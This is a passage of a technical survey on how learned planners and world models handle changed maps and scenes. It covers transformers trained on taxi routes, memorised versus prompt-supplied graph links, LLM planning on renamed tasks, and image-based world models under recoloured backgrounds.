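| Full corruption | The signal is so weak that an almost unrelated intersection is most active | 29% | 49% | 39% |
| Give-up slip | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and the position is noisy | 16% | 9% | 14% |

In the redrawn-map test, another 6% were unlucky draws, in which the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1% but random sampling picked one. The category boundaries depend on thresholds the experimenters chose, so the exact shares matter less than the common cause, which is noise in the position features. Removing it eliminated 80% of the probability of illegal moves in fatal slips, 90% in silent slips, 63% in full corruption and 74% in give-up slips. In the detour test, random edits of the same size removed at most 9%.

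### Detours and compression reconsidered

Forced moves in the detour test do not disrupt the random-walk model's representation of its position, though that is the natural reading of the test. Beckmann and colleagues compared forced moves with the model's own moves and found no special drop in the position signal after a forced one.

The effect of adversarial detours builds up over the whole trip. The move that the model ranks lowest usually points away from the destination, so with these detours at 75% of steps, the taxi is still about 30 moves from its goal after 60 moves. The position signal is weakest this late in a ride and this far from the destination. Of 10,000 such rides, 64% ended at the destination, 26% ended in an illegal move and 11% stopped in the wrong place. The same model had no trouble with detours at 1% or 10% of steps because they rarely take a ride that far off course.

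Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. In all 146, the activations at the end of both routes decoded to the correct intersection. The model still failed the compression test on 94 pairs because it accepted different continuations after the two routes. A low compression score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails to recognize that two routes end in the same place. In these pairs, the errors arose later, in the continuations.

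They confirmed this by keeping 60 pairs of routes fixed and changing only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 with destinations 1 to 4 moves away to 0.17 with destinations more than 60 moves away, even though the shared intersection still decoded correctly. Some of this fall is automatic, because the longer continuations contain about five times as many tokens and a single rejected token fails the pair. But the rate of illegal moves also rose, from 0.06 to 9.2 per thousand, so the extra length does not explain the whole fall.

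A high compression score can mislead too. After only 200 training steps, the smaller taxi model scored 0.40, close to its final 0.48, even though 98% of its rides contained an illegal move. It treated the two routes alike because it made the same mistakes after both.

### A partial repair

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move.

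| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn map, rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial detours at 75%, successful trips | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the illegal rides in the first test but only about a quarter of the failed detour trips. The results support the diagnosis, but most of the detour failures remain, perhaps partly because the edit leaves the noise in place and because some detour trips fail when the model stops in the wrong place. The edit is not a practical fix, because someone must track the taxi on the true map, and anyone who has that map can run a search program on it instead.

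### The models trained on efficient routes have weak maps

Most of this analysis concerns the random-walk model, which was by far the most robust of the three. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other two models, they got very different results.

| Training routes | Intersections well decoded | Teleportation works in most scenes | Next intersection read correctly | Legal moves exactly right | Compass error |
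|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 26° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18° |

The shortest-path and noisy-path models represent direction fairly well but the street map poorly. That seems to be enough for nearly perfect routes when there are no detours, and it is consistent with the collapse in their performance when the experimenters forced detours at just 1% of steps. The defense of the taxi model therefore applies only to the random-walk version. The original conclusion that the models had not recovered the street map looks right for the other two.

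The 12.7% figure makes the shortest-path model look slightly worse than it is, because it counts only intersections that decode correctly at least nine times in ten. In a separate comparison, overall accuracy was 54% with averaged features and 92% with a trained probe, so the activations contain a lot of information about position. But teleportation succeeded 21% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 36% for the averaged features. A researcher who relied on the probe alone would have greatly overestimated the quality of this model's map.

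Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because they count a map as recovered only if the model's outputs follow it after every possible route. The random-walk model still fails by that standard, however good its internal map is.

### Changing what the model learns to predict

Zhong and colleagues kept the shortest-path routes and changed the training objective to multi-token prediction. Predicting several tokens ahead should push a model to represent routes alike if they have the same future, but they show that it can also teach the model streets that don't exist. If the data contain only the routes A-C-E and B-D-E, training a simple model to predict E two steps ahead also strengthens the nonexistent link from A to D. Their fix ties each prediction to the internal state the model reaches when it follows the real route.

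The gains were small. With random detours at 1% of steps, the share of successful trips rose from 69% to 73%, and compression from 0.11 to 0.14. Their baseline is useful by itself because its detours never used the model's first choice, whereas Vafa and colleagues left unclear whether theirs did. The baseline score of 69.2% over 1,000 trips matches the original result. If every trip had 38 moves, that score would mean the model recovers from only about one detour in twenty.

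Teoh and colleagues instead changed the training objective on the random-walk data. In their method, next-latent prediction, the transformer still learns to predict the next token. They also train a small network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its final internal state and the next token. They train the transformer to reduce this network's errors too, which encourages it to form states that are easy to update one move at a time. After training, they discard the small network.

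Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model perfectly predicts both the next token and its own next internal state, each state must contain everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. The current state determines the probabilities of the next token, and the state and that token together determine the next state. These two steps repeat to the end of the route.

Next-latent prediction raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71, in addition to the gain of ten percentage points on random detours described in the previous section. Ordinary multi-token prediction did equally well on detours but did not improve compression. Beckmann and colleagues then ran harsher tests on two of these models, using adversarial detours and more distant destinations.

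| Random-walk model | Parameters | Teleportation works in most scenes | Next intersection read correctly | Steps with a slip | Detour success | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 billion | 94.0% | 89.2% | 1.52% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Small, next-token | 88 million | 88.5% | 81.9% | 0.56% | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| Small, next-latent | 88 million | 87.1% | 94.8% | 0.24% | 78.5% | 0.56 |

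Under these conditions, the advantage of next-latent prediction on detours shrank from ten percentage points to one. But it improved the representation of streets, as expected of an objective that rewards predicting where a move leads, and it more than halved the rate of slips.

The small models handle detours better than the original even though their maps are no more complete. They lose track of their position less often, which fits the diagnosis that this is the original's main problem. Their size is probably not the reason, because they were also trained with six passes through the data, while the original had one.

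The training routes still matter much more than the objective or model size. Beckmann and colleagues suggest improving them further by adding rides that are still far from their destination after many moves, but they have not tested this.

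## Old routes in memory against a new map in the prompt

The taxi model's only map was in its weights, so a driver had no way to tell it about a closed street. Other models receive a map in their input, which for a language model is the prompt. In principle this gives them the explicit planner's advantage, because someone can delete a street from the map and run the model again, but this only works if the model uses the map it is given. A model trained on many maps of one town may have learned the town's streets, and what it learned can conflict with the map in the prompt.

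### Stored links against supplied links

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, set up this conflict deliberately. They generated a random network of 10 points, where each possible link existed with probability 0.4, and enumerated 225,808 partial versions of it. Each training example listed the links of one partial map, a start, a goal and a route between them. This gave almost 4 million possible examples, and they trained a transformer from scratch on different shares of them. They tracked three scores:

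- Local accuracy is the share of routes that use only links in the supplied map.
- Exist accuracy is the share of routes whose links all exist in the full network, whether or not the prompt lists them.
- Global accuracy measures routes through the full network when the prompt gives only the start and the goal.

With 20% of the examples, the model learned the full network first and only later learned to follow the supplied map. In between, it often produced routes that were valid in the full network but used links missing from the prompt. Dai, Yang and colleagues call this path reuse. With 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 4,000, path reuse never went away. The training and validation losses kept falling, but the model stopped getting better at following the prompt.

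The ring of five intersections from the earlier sections shows why a model might rely on a memorized route. Each of the five streets can be open or closed, which gives 32 possible maps. G can be reached from A in 11 of them, and the usual route A-B-G is open in 8 of those 11. A model that ignores the prompt and always answers A-B-G is therefore right on 73% of the maps that have a solution.

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported the same order of learning. A model trained on parts of a 10-point network reached 100% Global accuracy early, while its Local accuracy rose gradually. With a 50-point network, Exist accuracy was higher than Local accuracy. It could not have been lower, because every link in a partial map is also in the full network, but the gap shows that the model sometimes used links found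 only in the full network. Each partial map of the larger network included up to 10 points and every link among them, so the model must have been routing through points that weren't on the map in the prompt.

Circuit tracing, which follows a prediction back through a model's internal features, showed that the models could use both the map in the prompt and their memory. In one trace, a model choosing the first step from point 4 to point 7 combined the supplied links 4–5 and 5–7. Given a single point and no map, models also recalled its neighbors from memory. But the evidence that models sometimes follow memory instead of the supplied map comes from the accuracy scores, and the traces don't explain what determines which one a model follows.

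### Links that never existed

The links in a reused path exist in some map, but Dai, Yang and colleagues also found models inventing links in a separate experiment with no map in the prompt. They used networks of 1,000 points grouped into communities, with many links inside each community and few between them, and trained six-layer transformers on 90% of the possible routes. Accuracy was nearly perfect at first, then fell as training continued, from 1.00 to 0.98 in one network with 10 communities and from 0.97 to 0.85 in one with 50. In a network they examined closely, the most common error was a jump to a point three links away. In a pattern they call path compression, the jumps tended to skip sparsely connected points that bridge two communities and land on well-connected ones.

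Their explanation is that the model mixes up what comes next with what comes soon. Suppose ten side streets leave a depot, all ten lead to the same square, and drivers use them equally often. Each side street is the next step on 10% of routes, but the square is the step after that on all of them. If the model's prediction gives 90% of the weight to the next step and 10% to the step after it, each side street gets 9% and the square gets 10%. The model's top prediction is then a direct street from the depot to the square, which doesn't exist.

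Adding layers did not prevent this, and the same trend appeared in three transformer architectures. Further training helped most when it used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using real links, which raised accuracy by up to about 0.3. Further training on example routes raised accuracy by at most about 0.2 and sometimes made badly affected models worse.

In these experiments, models reused old links when trained too little and invented new ones when trained too much. The second result applies only to routes from memory. The path-compression experiment doesn't test whether models would still use an invented link when the prompt supplies a map without it.

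### Reading the map by the wrong rule

A model can also mishandle a new map when it has no old one in memory. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict which pairs of points in a graph are connected by some route. They used a different random graph each time, given as a table of direct links. A planner must be able to do at least this after a closure, to know whether the goal is still reachable.

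The training graphs had 20 points, with an 8% chance of a link between any two. Two-layer transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of this type, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains or two separate ten-point cliques (groups in which every point links to every other). One wrong pair was enough for a whole graph to count as wrong. Neither adding layers nor searching extensively over training settings fixed the problem.

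The models had learned to rely on how many links each point has. In random graphs, two points with many links are usually connected. Points in the training graphs average about 1.5 links, while most points in a chain have 2 and every point in a ten-point clique has 9, so this rule wrongly predicts that the two halves are connected. It would also barely detect some closures. If a single street joined the two cliques, closing it would disconnect 100 pairs of points but change the link counts only at the street's two ends, from 10 to 9.

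The correct algorithm multiplies the table of links by itself. Let M be the table, with a 1 for each direct link and for each point paired with itself. An entry of M^k is positive exactly when a route of at most k steps joins the two points. On the ring, the entry for A and G is zero in M and positive in M², because the shortest route, A-B-G, has two steps. After the B-G link closes, the entry is zero in M² and positive in M³, because the shortest remaining route, A-C-D-G, has three.

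Ye and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer in which each layer can multiply three copies of what it has computed so far, so its reach triples with each layer. They prove that L layers can solve every graph in which connected points are at most 3^L steps apart. With nonnegative weights, no such model can solve every graph with longer distances.

Two layers therefore reach nine steps, exactly the length of a ten-point chain, so the failing transformers were deep enough. They failed because of their training data. Some of the random graphs contained connected points more than nine steps apart. The algorithm misses those pairs, but the link-counting rule often gets them right, so training on them strengthens the rule. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned a method that also worked on the two chains, and its results on the cliques improved.

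Training data could also be too easy. A one-layer model with a reach of three steps failed at distance three when trained only on distances of up to two. The training graphs had to include distances up to the model's limit, but few beyond it. More varied training routes made the taxi model robust, but variety can be harmful if it includes many cases that the model can only get right by a shortcut.

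### Why a stored map can be easier to use

Although stored links cause trouble, models plan better with them than with the whole map in the prompt on one well-studied puzzle, the path-star task. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced this task, in which several separate arms of equal length extend from a central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the center and the end of one arm. The model has to output that arm, starting from the center.

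Working backward from the goal, as the explicit planner in the first section did, makes this easy because each point on an arm has only one neighbor closer to the center. But transformers trained to predict the next token fail even on tiny versions and end up picking an arm at random, which is right 20% of the time when there are five arms.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains how the training method causes this. During training, the model is given the correct route so far and predicts the next point. Once it has the first point on the arm, it can find each later point with a single lookup in the list of links, so nearly all of the training signal goes into learning that lookup. Only the first step requires planning, and the model has to learn it without feedback on the intermediate steps.

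Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, tested the same puzzle with the map stored in the model's weights instead of given in the prompt. They trained each model on one fixed star, using its individual links in both directions and the routes to the ends of some arms. They then tested the model on the remaining arms, whose links it had seen only one at a time. On stars with as many as 50,000 points, the models chose the right first step with up to 100% accuracy, even when the only part of the routes they had been trained to predict was the first step on 75% of the arms.

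When the map was in memory, the model learned similar representations for points on the same arm. To choose the first step, it only has to find the neighbor of the center whose representation best matches the goal's, whereas with a plain lookup table of links it would have to chain up to ten lookups together. These similarities emerged even when the experimenters trained a model on single links and no routes. In the prompt version, each example has a new star with shuffled labels, so the model cannot learn such similarities in advance.

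The same property could make a stored map hard to correct. If someone swapped the outer halves of two arms, only two links would change, but every point in those halves would be stored near the wrong arm. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this kind of memory may limit how well people can edit a model's stored knowledge.

Transformers can learn to solve the prompt version. Teoh and colleagues solved close to 100% of path-star graphs of every shape they tried using next-latent prediction, the training method from the previous section. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on a star with five arms of length five for a model that also learns to predict the order in which later tokens appear. Ordinary next-token training and two versions of multi-token prediction did not achieve this. Writing out the search is a less reliable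 fix for small models. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), models trained to continue a step-by-step search still struggled as the graphs grew.

### Language models on renamed and redrawn problems

Large language models have seen far more text than these small transformers, but early ones still planned badly. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues introduced CogEval, a testing protocol based on human experiments, and applied it to eight language models, including GPT-4. The models handled some simple maps but also proposed moves that the described map didn't allow, or went in loops.

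Newer models are much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They tested the models without tools and gave them the rules in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions and their effects. They then replaced every meaningful name with a random string and ran the tests again. The latest version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026.

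| Solver | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solved tasks when they were renamed, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, but it used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. In its written reasoning for four of the eight domains, the model often identified the original puzzle from its structure, so memory may have helped there. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognized, which suggests that recognition doesn't explain its small loss.

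Renaming changes only a task's appearance, because the correct plan stays the same. This experiment therefore shows how much a model depends on familiar words, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model would accept a new rule that contradicts what it remembers. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on the same 40 block-stacking tasks with different shares of the names replaced. The model solved 27 tasks with the original names and 16 when all the names were meaningless.

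Models do worse when streets are closed, which is a structural change. *MapReason-OSM* (Venkatanarayanan and Isaac, 2026) gave models street maps of ten American downtowns and asked for routes as lists of labeled markers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each gave legal routes in 98% of ordinary tasks. When a red cross marked a closed segment that forced a detour, they scored 56% and 57%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did best of the seven models on closures, with 63%.

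These figures can't be attributed to old routes in memory without further tests. The maps were images, so a model might have misread the cross or its position. The ordinary tasks also used different trips, not the same trips with the street open. The scoring program fills in the streets between the markers, so a model could also fail by listing too few markers. A cleaner test would give the same trip as text, with and without the closure, in both a real city and a renamed copy of it. If a model did worse with the real names, that would suggest its memory of the city was the cause. The tested models have newer successors, so the scores are a record of the first half of 2026, not an upper limit.

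### Leaving the search to a program

A language model can translate a planning problem into a formal description and pass it to an explicit planner instead of doing the search itself. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6 solved 56%, 98% and 61% of the tasks in three domains when planning directly, and GPT-5.2 solved 42%, 64% and 6%. The best results in all three domains came from a system that translated the tasks for a planner and used the planner's error messages to repair the translation.

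A model can also write part of the planner. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write, for each of ten domains, a Python function that estimates how far a situation is from the goal. A simple program then always moves to a situation with a lower estimate. Whenever this program got stuck on a training task, the experimenters showed the model that situation and asked for a new version of the function. The model needed 3.4 attempts on average. The finished functions solved about 623 of 900 new and mostly much larger tasks, compared with 298 for a standard hand-designed estimate combined with a full search. The program got stuck once in 2,700 test runs, and the other failures came from the time limit.

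This arrangement handles a changed map well because the program takes the map as data and generates its moves from the supplied rules. If a street is closed, the function may give a misleading estimate and the program may get stuck, but its route cannot use that street. Memory can still affect how the model writes the function. Pereira and colleagues kept the familiar names, and *GenePlan* (2026) reports that removing meaningful names severely impaired an older model's (GPT-4o's) ability to write working planning programs.

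The approach extends to robot problems that combine choosing actions with finding physically possible movements. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026), Claude Code running Opus 5 wrote one program for many instances of a problem and achieved a higher success rate than the baseline planner.

Language-model agents can still struggle when they have access to a good route-finder. *MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real requests from more than 350 cities and let them call a commercial map service. The agents were competent at basic route planning but struggled considerably with requests that added preferences or constraints, such as roads to avoid. The map service handles the search, but the agent still has to turn "avoid this road" into a request that the service will follow.

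## World models that plan from images under changes of color, shape and background

A robot that plans from camera images must first work out the state of the world from the pixels, whereas a map in a prompt already names its places and links. Several recent world models learn to do this from recorded images and actions. They plan well in familiar scenes, but repainting the background can make most of their plans fail, even though the correct plan stays the same.

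### From an image to a plan

These models use the encoder, predictor and search program described in the first section. In symbols, the encoder E gives the latent state s = E(o) for the current image o, and the predictor P works forward from s one action at a time:

ŝ₁ = P(s, a₀), ŝ₂ = P(ŝ₁, a₁), and so on.

The goal is also an image, which the encoder turns into a latent state g. For a plan of H steps, the search program computes the squared distance between the predicted end and the goal:

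C = ‖ŝ_H − g‖².

The system has no other description of the task, so it treats a plan as good whenever this cost is low.

Actions here are continuous, so a program can't try every plan. Most of these systems use the cross-entropy method, which narrows the range of plans in rounds. With the settings that Maes and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Start with a bell curve for each number in the plan, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.
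2. Draw 300 plans at random from these curves.
3. Run each plan through the predictor and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest costs, the "elites".
5. Move the center of each curve to the elites' average, and set its width to their standard deviation.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until 30 rounds are complete, then output the final centers as the plan.

One plan therefore takes 9,000 imagined trips. Each plan covers 25 moves, and the agent carries out all of them before planning again. An episode ends after 50 moves, so the agent has only one chance to correct a bad first plan.

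### How a harmless change moves the distance

When a color changes, the encoder produces a different latent state for the same arrangement of objects. The predictor starts from that state, so the predicted final state of every plan also changes, as does the plan's cost.

In the simplest case, the new color adds the same vector v to the predicted end x of every plan and leaves the goal where it was. The cost of a plan becomes

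‖x + v − g‖² = ‖x − g‖² + 2v·(x − g) + ‖v‖².

The last term is the same for all plans, so it can't affect their order, but the middle term can. Suppose a latent state has only two numbers and the goal is at (0, 0). Plan 1 ends at (1, 0), a squared distance of 1 from the goal, and plan 2 ends at (0, 2), a squared distance of 4. If v is (2, 0), the squared distances become 9 and 8, and the search picks the worse plan. If v is (0, 3), a larger shift, they become 10 and 25, and the search still picks the right one. The effect on the order depends on the shift's component along the difference between the plans' end states.

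If the goal image shows the new color too, and the encoder shifts it by the same v, the two shifts cancel. But a neural network may shift different images by different amounts, and the predictor can enlarge or shrink the shift at each step. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, prove a bound for this general case. If a visual change moves a plan's predicted end by a distance r, the plan's cost changes by at most r times the sum of the end's distances from the goal before and after the move. The best plan stays the best if every other plan's cost is higher by more than the sum of the two plans' bounds. In the cross-entropy method, the elites need a similar margin over the other plans in every round, because changing even one elite changes the curves that produce the next round's plans.

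Training does little to keep the background out of the latent state. A background that never moves is the easiest part of an image to predict, so a model can lower its prediction error by encoding it. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a bias toward "slow features" and notes that large pretrained image encoders also pick up information irrelevant to control.

Larger robot models that predict video can produce scenes that drift back toward their training data. *ST-WAM* (2026) reports that this clearly happened in 71% of 180 predictions made under new backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. A modified model raised real-world success under such changes from 25.8% to 61.5%.

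### Push-T with new colors, sizes and shapes

Push-T is a simulated task in which a round blue agent pushes a T-shaped block across a white canvas. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual criteria for success. The combined position error of the agent and block must be under 20 pixels, and the block must be within 20° of its target angle. The target comes from an image recorded 25 moves after the starting point in the same trajectory, so it is always reachable. The canvas also contains a green T, called the anchor, which is only part of the background in tests of this kind.

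Maes and colleagues tested three world models trained on the same expert demonstrations. LeWM and PLDM learn their encoder and predictor together from scratch. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an encoder already trained on a large set of images, and learns only the predictor. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes when one property changes.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
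| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Agent color | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Block color | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Canvas color | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Anchor color | 14.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Agent size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Block size | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Anchor size | 26.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Agent shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Changing the agent's color cuts LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 12.0%, and changing the canvas color cuts it to 6.0%. Recoloring the anchor lowers success almost as much as recoloring the agent, although the anchor is not part of the task. PLDM's results are similar, except that changing the agent's shape does not lower its success rate.

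The effect of a color change depends on the new color. When Maes and colleagues moved LeWM's background around the color wheel, success stayed high near the original white and along the green axis, but collapsed for most stronger reds, blues and purples. They suggest that green is safer because the anchor is green in the training images. They also added small squares to the image as distractors. The models still succeeded with a few squares, but their success rate fell quickly as the number grew.

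Maes and colleagues don't state how many episodes each score is based on. Every score under a change is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 episodes per score, while the score of 50.8% fits 130 successes in 256 episodes. With 50 episodes, a score near 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. LeWM's drops in score are too large to be chance, but the difference between its scores of 12% and 6% would be only three episodes.

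### Why the scores start so low

On expert data, LeWM succeeded in 94% of episodes, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. The baselines in the table are much lower because the starts and goals there come from trajectories of an agent that moved at random, which produces arrangements of agent and block that rarely appear in expert demonstrations. The taxi models trained on efficient routes struggled similarly after detours.

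This matters most for DINO-WM, whose largest drop in success, from 92% to 20%, comes before anything changes color. The first version of the study, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), makes the model look far more sensitive to color. Its table has the same DINO-WM scores under changes but gives 94.0% as the score with no change, so a reader would conclude that a new agent color cuts success from 94% to 18%. However, the text of that version reports 12.0% on random-policy states without any visual change, and the later version's table gives 20.0% instead of 94.0%.

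Compared with a baseline of 12% or 20%, most of DINO-WM's scores under changes are no worse than chance could explain. The drop to 4% with a new agent size is probably real. The drop from 20% to 10% with a new canvas color is a difference of only five episodes, if the baseline also rests on 50. DINO-WM's scores are therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of color, because its baseline success rate is already too low to fall much further.

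### Low prediction error, bad plans

Maes and colleagues measured prediction error for LeWM and PLDM on 256 trajectories in each of four settings: expert training data, new expert data, random-policy data, and random-policy data with all the properties varied at once. Error rose as the settings became less familiar. Within each setting, however, successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors for both models, so prediction error was not a reliable way to identify the plans that failed.

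Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, help explain this. They restarted the simulator from the same state many times, carried out different plans, and split the average squared error into two parts. Let p be a plan's predicted end, z its real end, and p̄ and z̄ the averages over all plans. Then

average of ‖p − z‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(p − p̄) − (z − z̄)‖².

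The first part is an error that all plans share, and the second is an error in the predicted differences between plans. A model that places the block too far left in every predicted future has a large shared error but may still rank the plans correctly. If a model predicts nearly the same future for every plan, its total error can be small, but the search has almost no basis for choosing among them. The shared error can still do harm, because it affects the costs in the same way as v did above.

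Min and colleagues tested four other kinds of model on four tasks. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the error shared across plans was larger than the error that differed between them. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate test of LeWM on Push-T, correcting the shared error worked better.

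For LeWM on Push-T, the predicted costs had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the plans' real errors. When Min and colleagues replaced the predicted end states with encodings of the actual outcomes, the correlation rose to 0.63. The encoder therefore retained a good deal of information about which plans were better, but much of it was lost in prediction. These comparisons used 300 plans from the last round of a search that had already removed the obviously bad ones, so the rest were hard to rank.

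The most extreme case is a collapsed model, which maps every image to nearly the same latent state. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWM's training that prevents collapse, prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but planning success also fell on every task.

Even an accurate prediction helps a planner only if the measured distance to the goal reflects the number of steps needed to reach it. On the toy map with B–G closed, B is still next to G in a straight line but four steps away by road. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) makes the same point about walls and distances between latent states. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the distance to the goal. Their scores for predicting spatial distance were 0.44, 0.99 and 0.82, and their planning success rates were 26%, 88% and 98%, so the method that planned best was second-best at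 predicting distance. In *VPFlow* (2026), a planner reached its goals despite large errors in its predicted latent states, because its estimates of how good those states were stayed accurate.

Prediction error is also a poor way to detect other changes. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a robot's motors stop responding as expected, the raw prediction error combines the effect of the fault with the model's ordinary mistakes.

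### Pretrained features and object slots

New colors and backgrounds should affect an encoder less if it was trained on a large, varied set of images, which contains many more of both than the Push-T recordings do. Nazirjonov and colleagues compared DINO-WM, LeWM and their own object-based model, using the same search settings as Maes and colleagues. When they recolored objects in Push-T, DINO-WM's success rate fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. New background colors were hard for all three models and hardest for LeWM.

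On a second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, DINO-WM stayed close to its normal score under every change. LeWM's score fell to nearly 48%, the score that random actions achieve, when the background color or camera angle changed. LeWM's weakness therefore does not come only from the random-policy states that Maes and colleagues used.

This may be due to how each model measures distance. LeWM compresses the whole image into one vector, so a change anywhere in the image can alter the entire vector. DINO-WM keeps a separate vector for each small patch and averages the squared distance over the patches. A new agent color mainly affects the few patches that show the agent, while a new background affects nearly all of them.

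Object-based models divide the image into "slots", each of which is a vector meant to represent one object. With K slots, the cost is

C = (1/K) Σ ‖ŝ_k − g_k‖²,

where ŝ_k is the predicted state of slot k and g_k is its goal. If the encoder separates the objects well, recoloring one should mainly disturb one term of the sum. The object-based model succeeded in 84.7% of Push-T episodes in familiar conditions, averaged over three random seeds with 50 goals, and it lost the least when the objects' appearance changed.

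But DINO-WM came close to matching it, and both models build on similar pretrained features. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore think that these features, more than the slots, are the main source of robustness. Slot quality still mattered, and success was 74.7% with another encoder, whose slots mixed objects with the background. Across training checkpoints of the better encoder, slot quality and planning success correlated at 0.96, although the gains leveled off once the slots were good. Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) also found in *Slot-MPC* that an object-based model planned better than models without slots, but they only tested familiar conditions.

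### Why a new shape is harder than a new color

All three models that Nazirjonov and colleagues tested failed when an object had a new shape. The researchers attribute this to the effect of shape on contact. A push that turns a T-shaped block may slide a square one straight ahead, so predictions learned from the old shape are wrong even if the encoder recognizes the new block perfectly.

Making the encoder ignore shape would make this worse, because the predictor would lose the information it needs to predict a different movement. A new block shape is partly a change in physical dynamics under the classification in the first section. Robustness to color and lighting doesn't address that part, so a model would need either training on several shapes or new data about how the block moves.

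The one exception in the earlier table is PLDM, which scored 52.0% with a new agent shape and 50.8% without it. It scored 14.0% with a new block shape, so it was not robust to new shapes in general. Nazirjonov and colleagues did not test PLDM.

### Random backgrounds in training

A direct way to make a model ignore the background is to vary the background during training, which is called domain randomization. Toso and colleagues tried this with DINO-WM on PointMaze, in which a ball must reach a target in a small maze. They gave 40% of the training data random background colors and gradients, and kept each background fixed within a trajectory so that the model wouldn't learn to treat color changes as effects of its actions.

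The table compares ordinary DINO-WM with this version and a third that uses bisimulation training. The first row gives success rates. The other rows give the percentage of those successes that each model lost, so a negative number is a gain.

| Condition | DINO-WM | Randomized backgrounds | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original background (success rate) | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Slight color change | 10.0 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
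| Color gradient | 25.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Large color change | 30.0 | 17.1 | −10.3 |
| Large color gradient | 40.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Moving colored dots | 2.5 | 0.0 | −5.1 |

Randomization eliminated the loss for the slight color change and the ordinary gradient. With the large gradient, which was outside the range of backgrounds used in training, the model lost 22% of its successes (9 of 41), compared with 40% without randomization. Each condition had 50 episodes.

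The method is simple and didn't reduce performance on the original background, but somebody has to guess in advance what will change. It is also easier to use in a simulator, where a programmer can repaint the background, than with recordings from a real robot.

### Training states to match by what happens next

Bisimulation can define what a model should ignore without listing backgrounds. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and the same actions lead from them to bisimilar states. Two images of a maze that differ only in background are bisimilar because the background doesn't affect where the ball rolls.

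Toso and colleagues added a small encoder on top of DINOv2 that reduces each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. They trained it so that the distance between two states w and w′ would match the distance between their predicted next states, multiplied by a constant γ below 1. For a pair of states with actions a and a′, the loss is

(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²,

where T is the predictor. They left out the reward part of the definition because these world models train without rewards.

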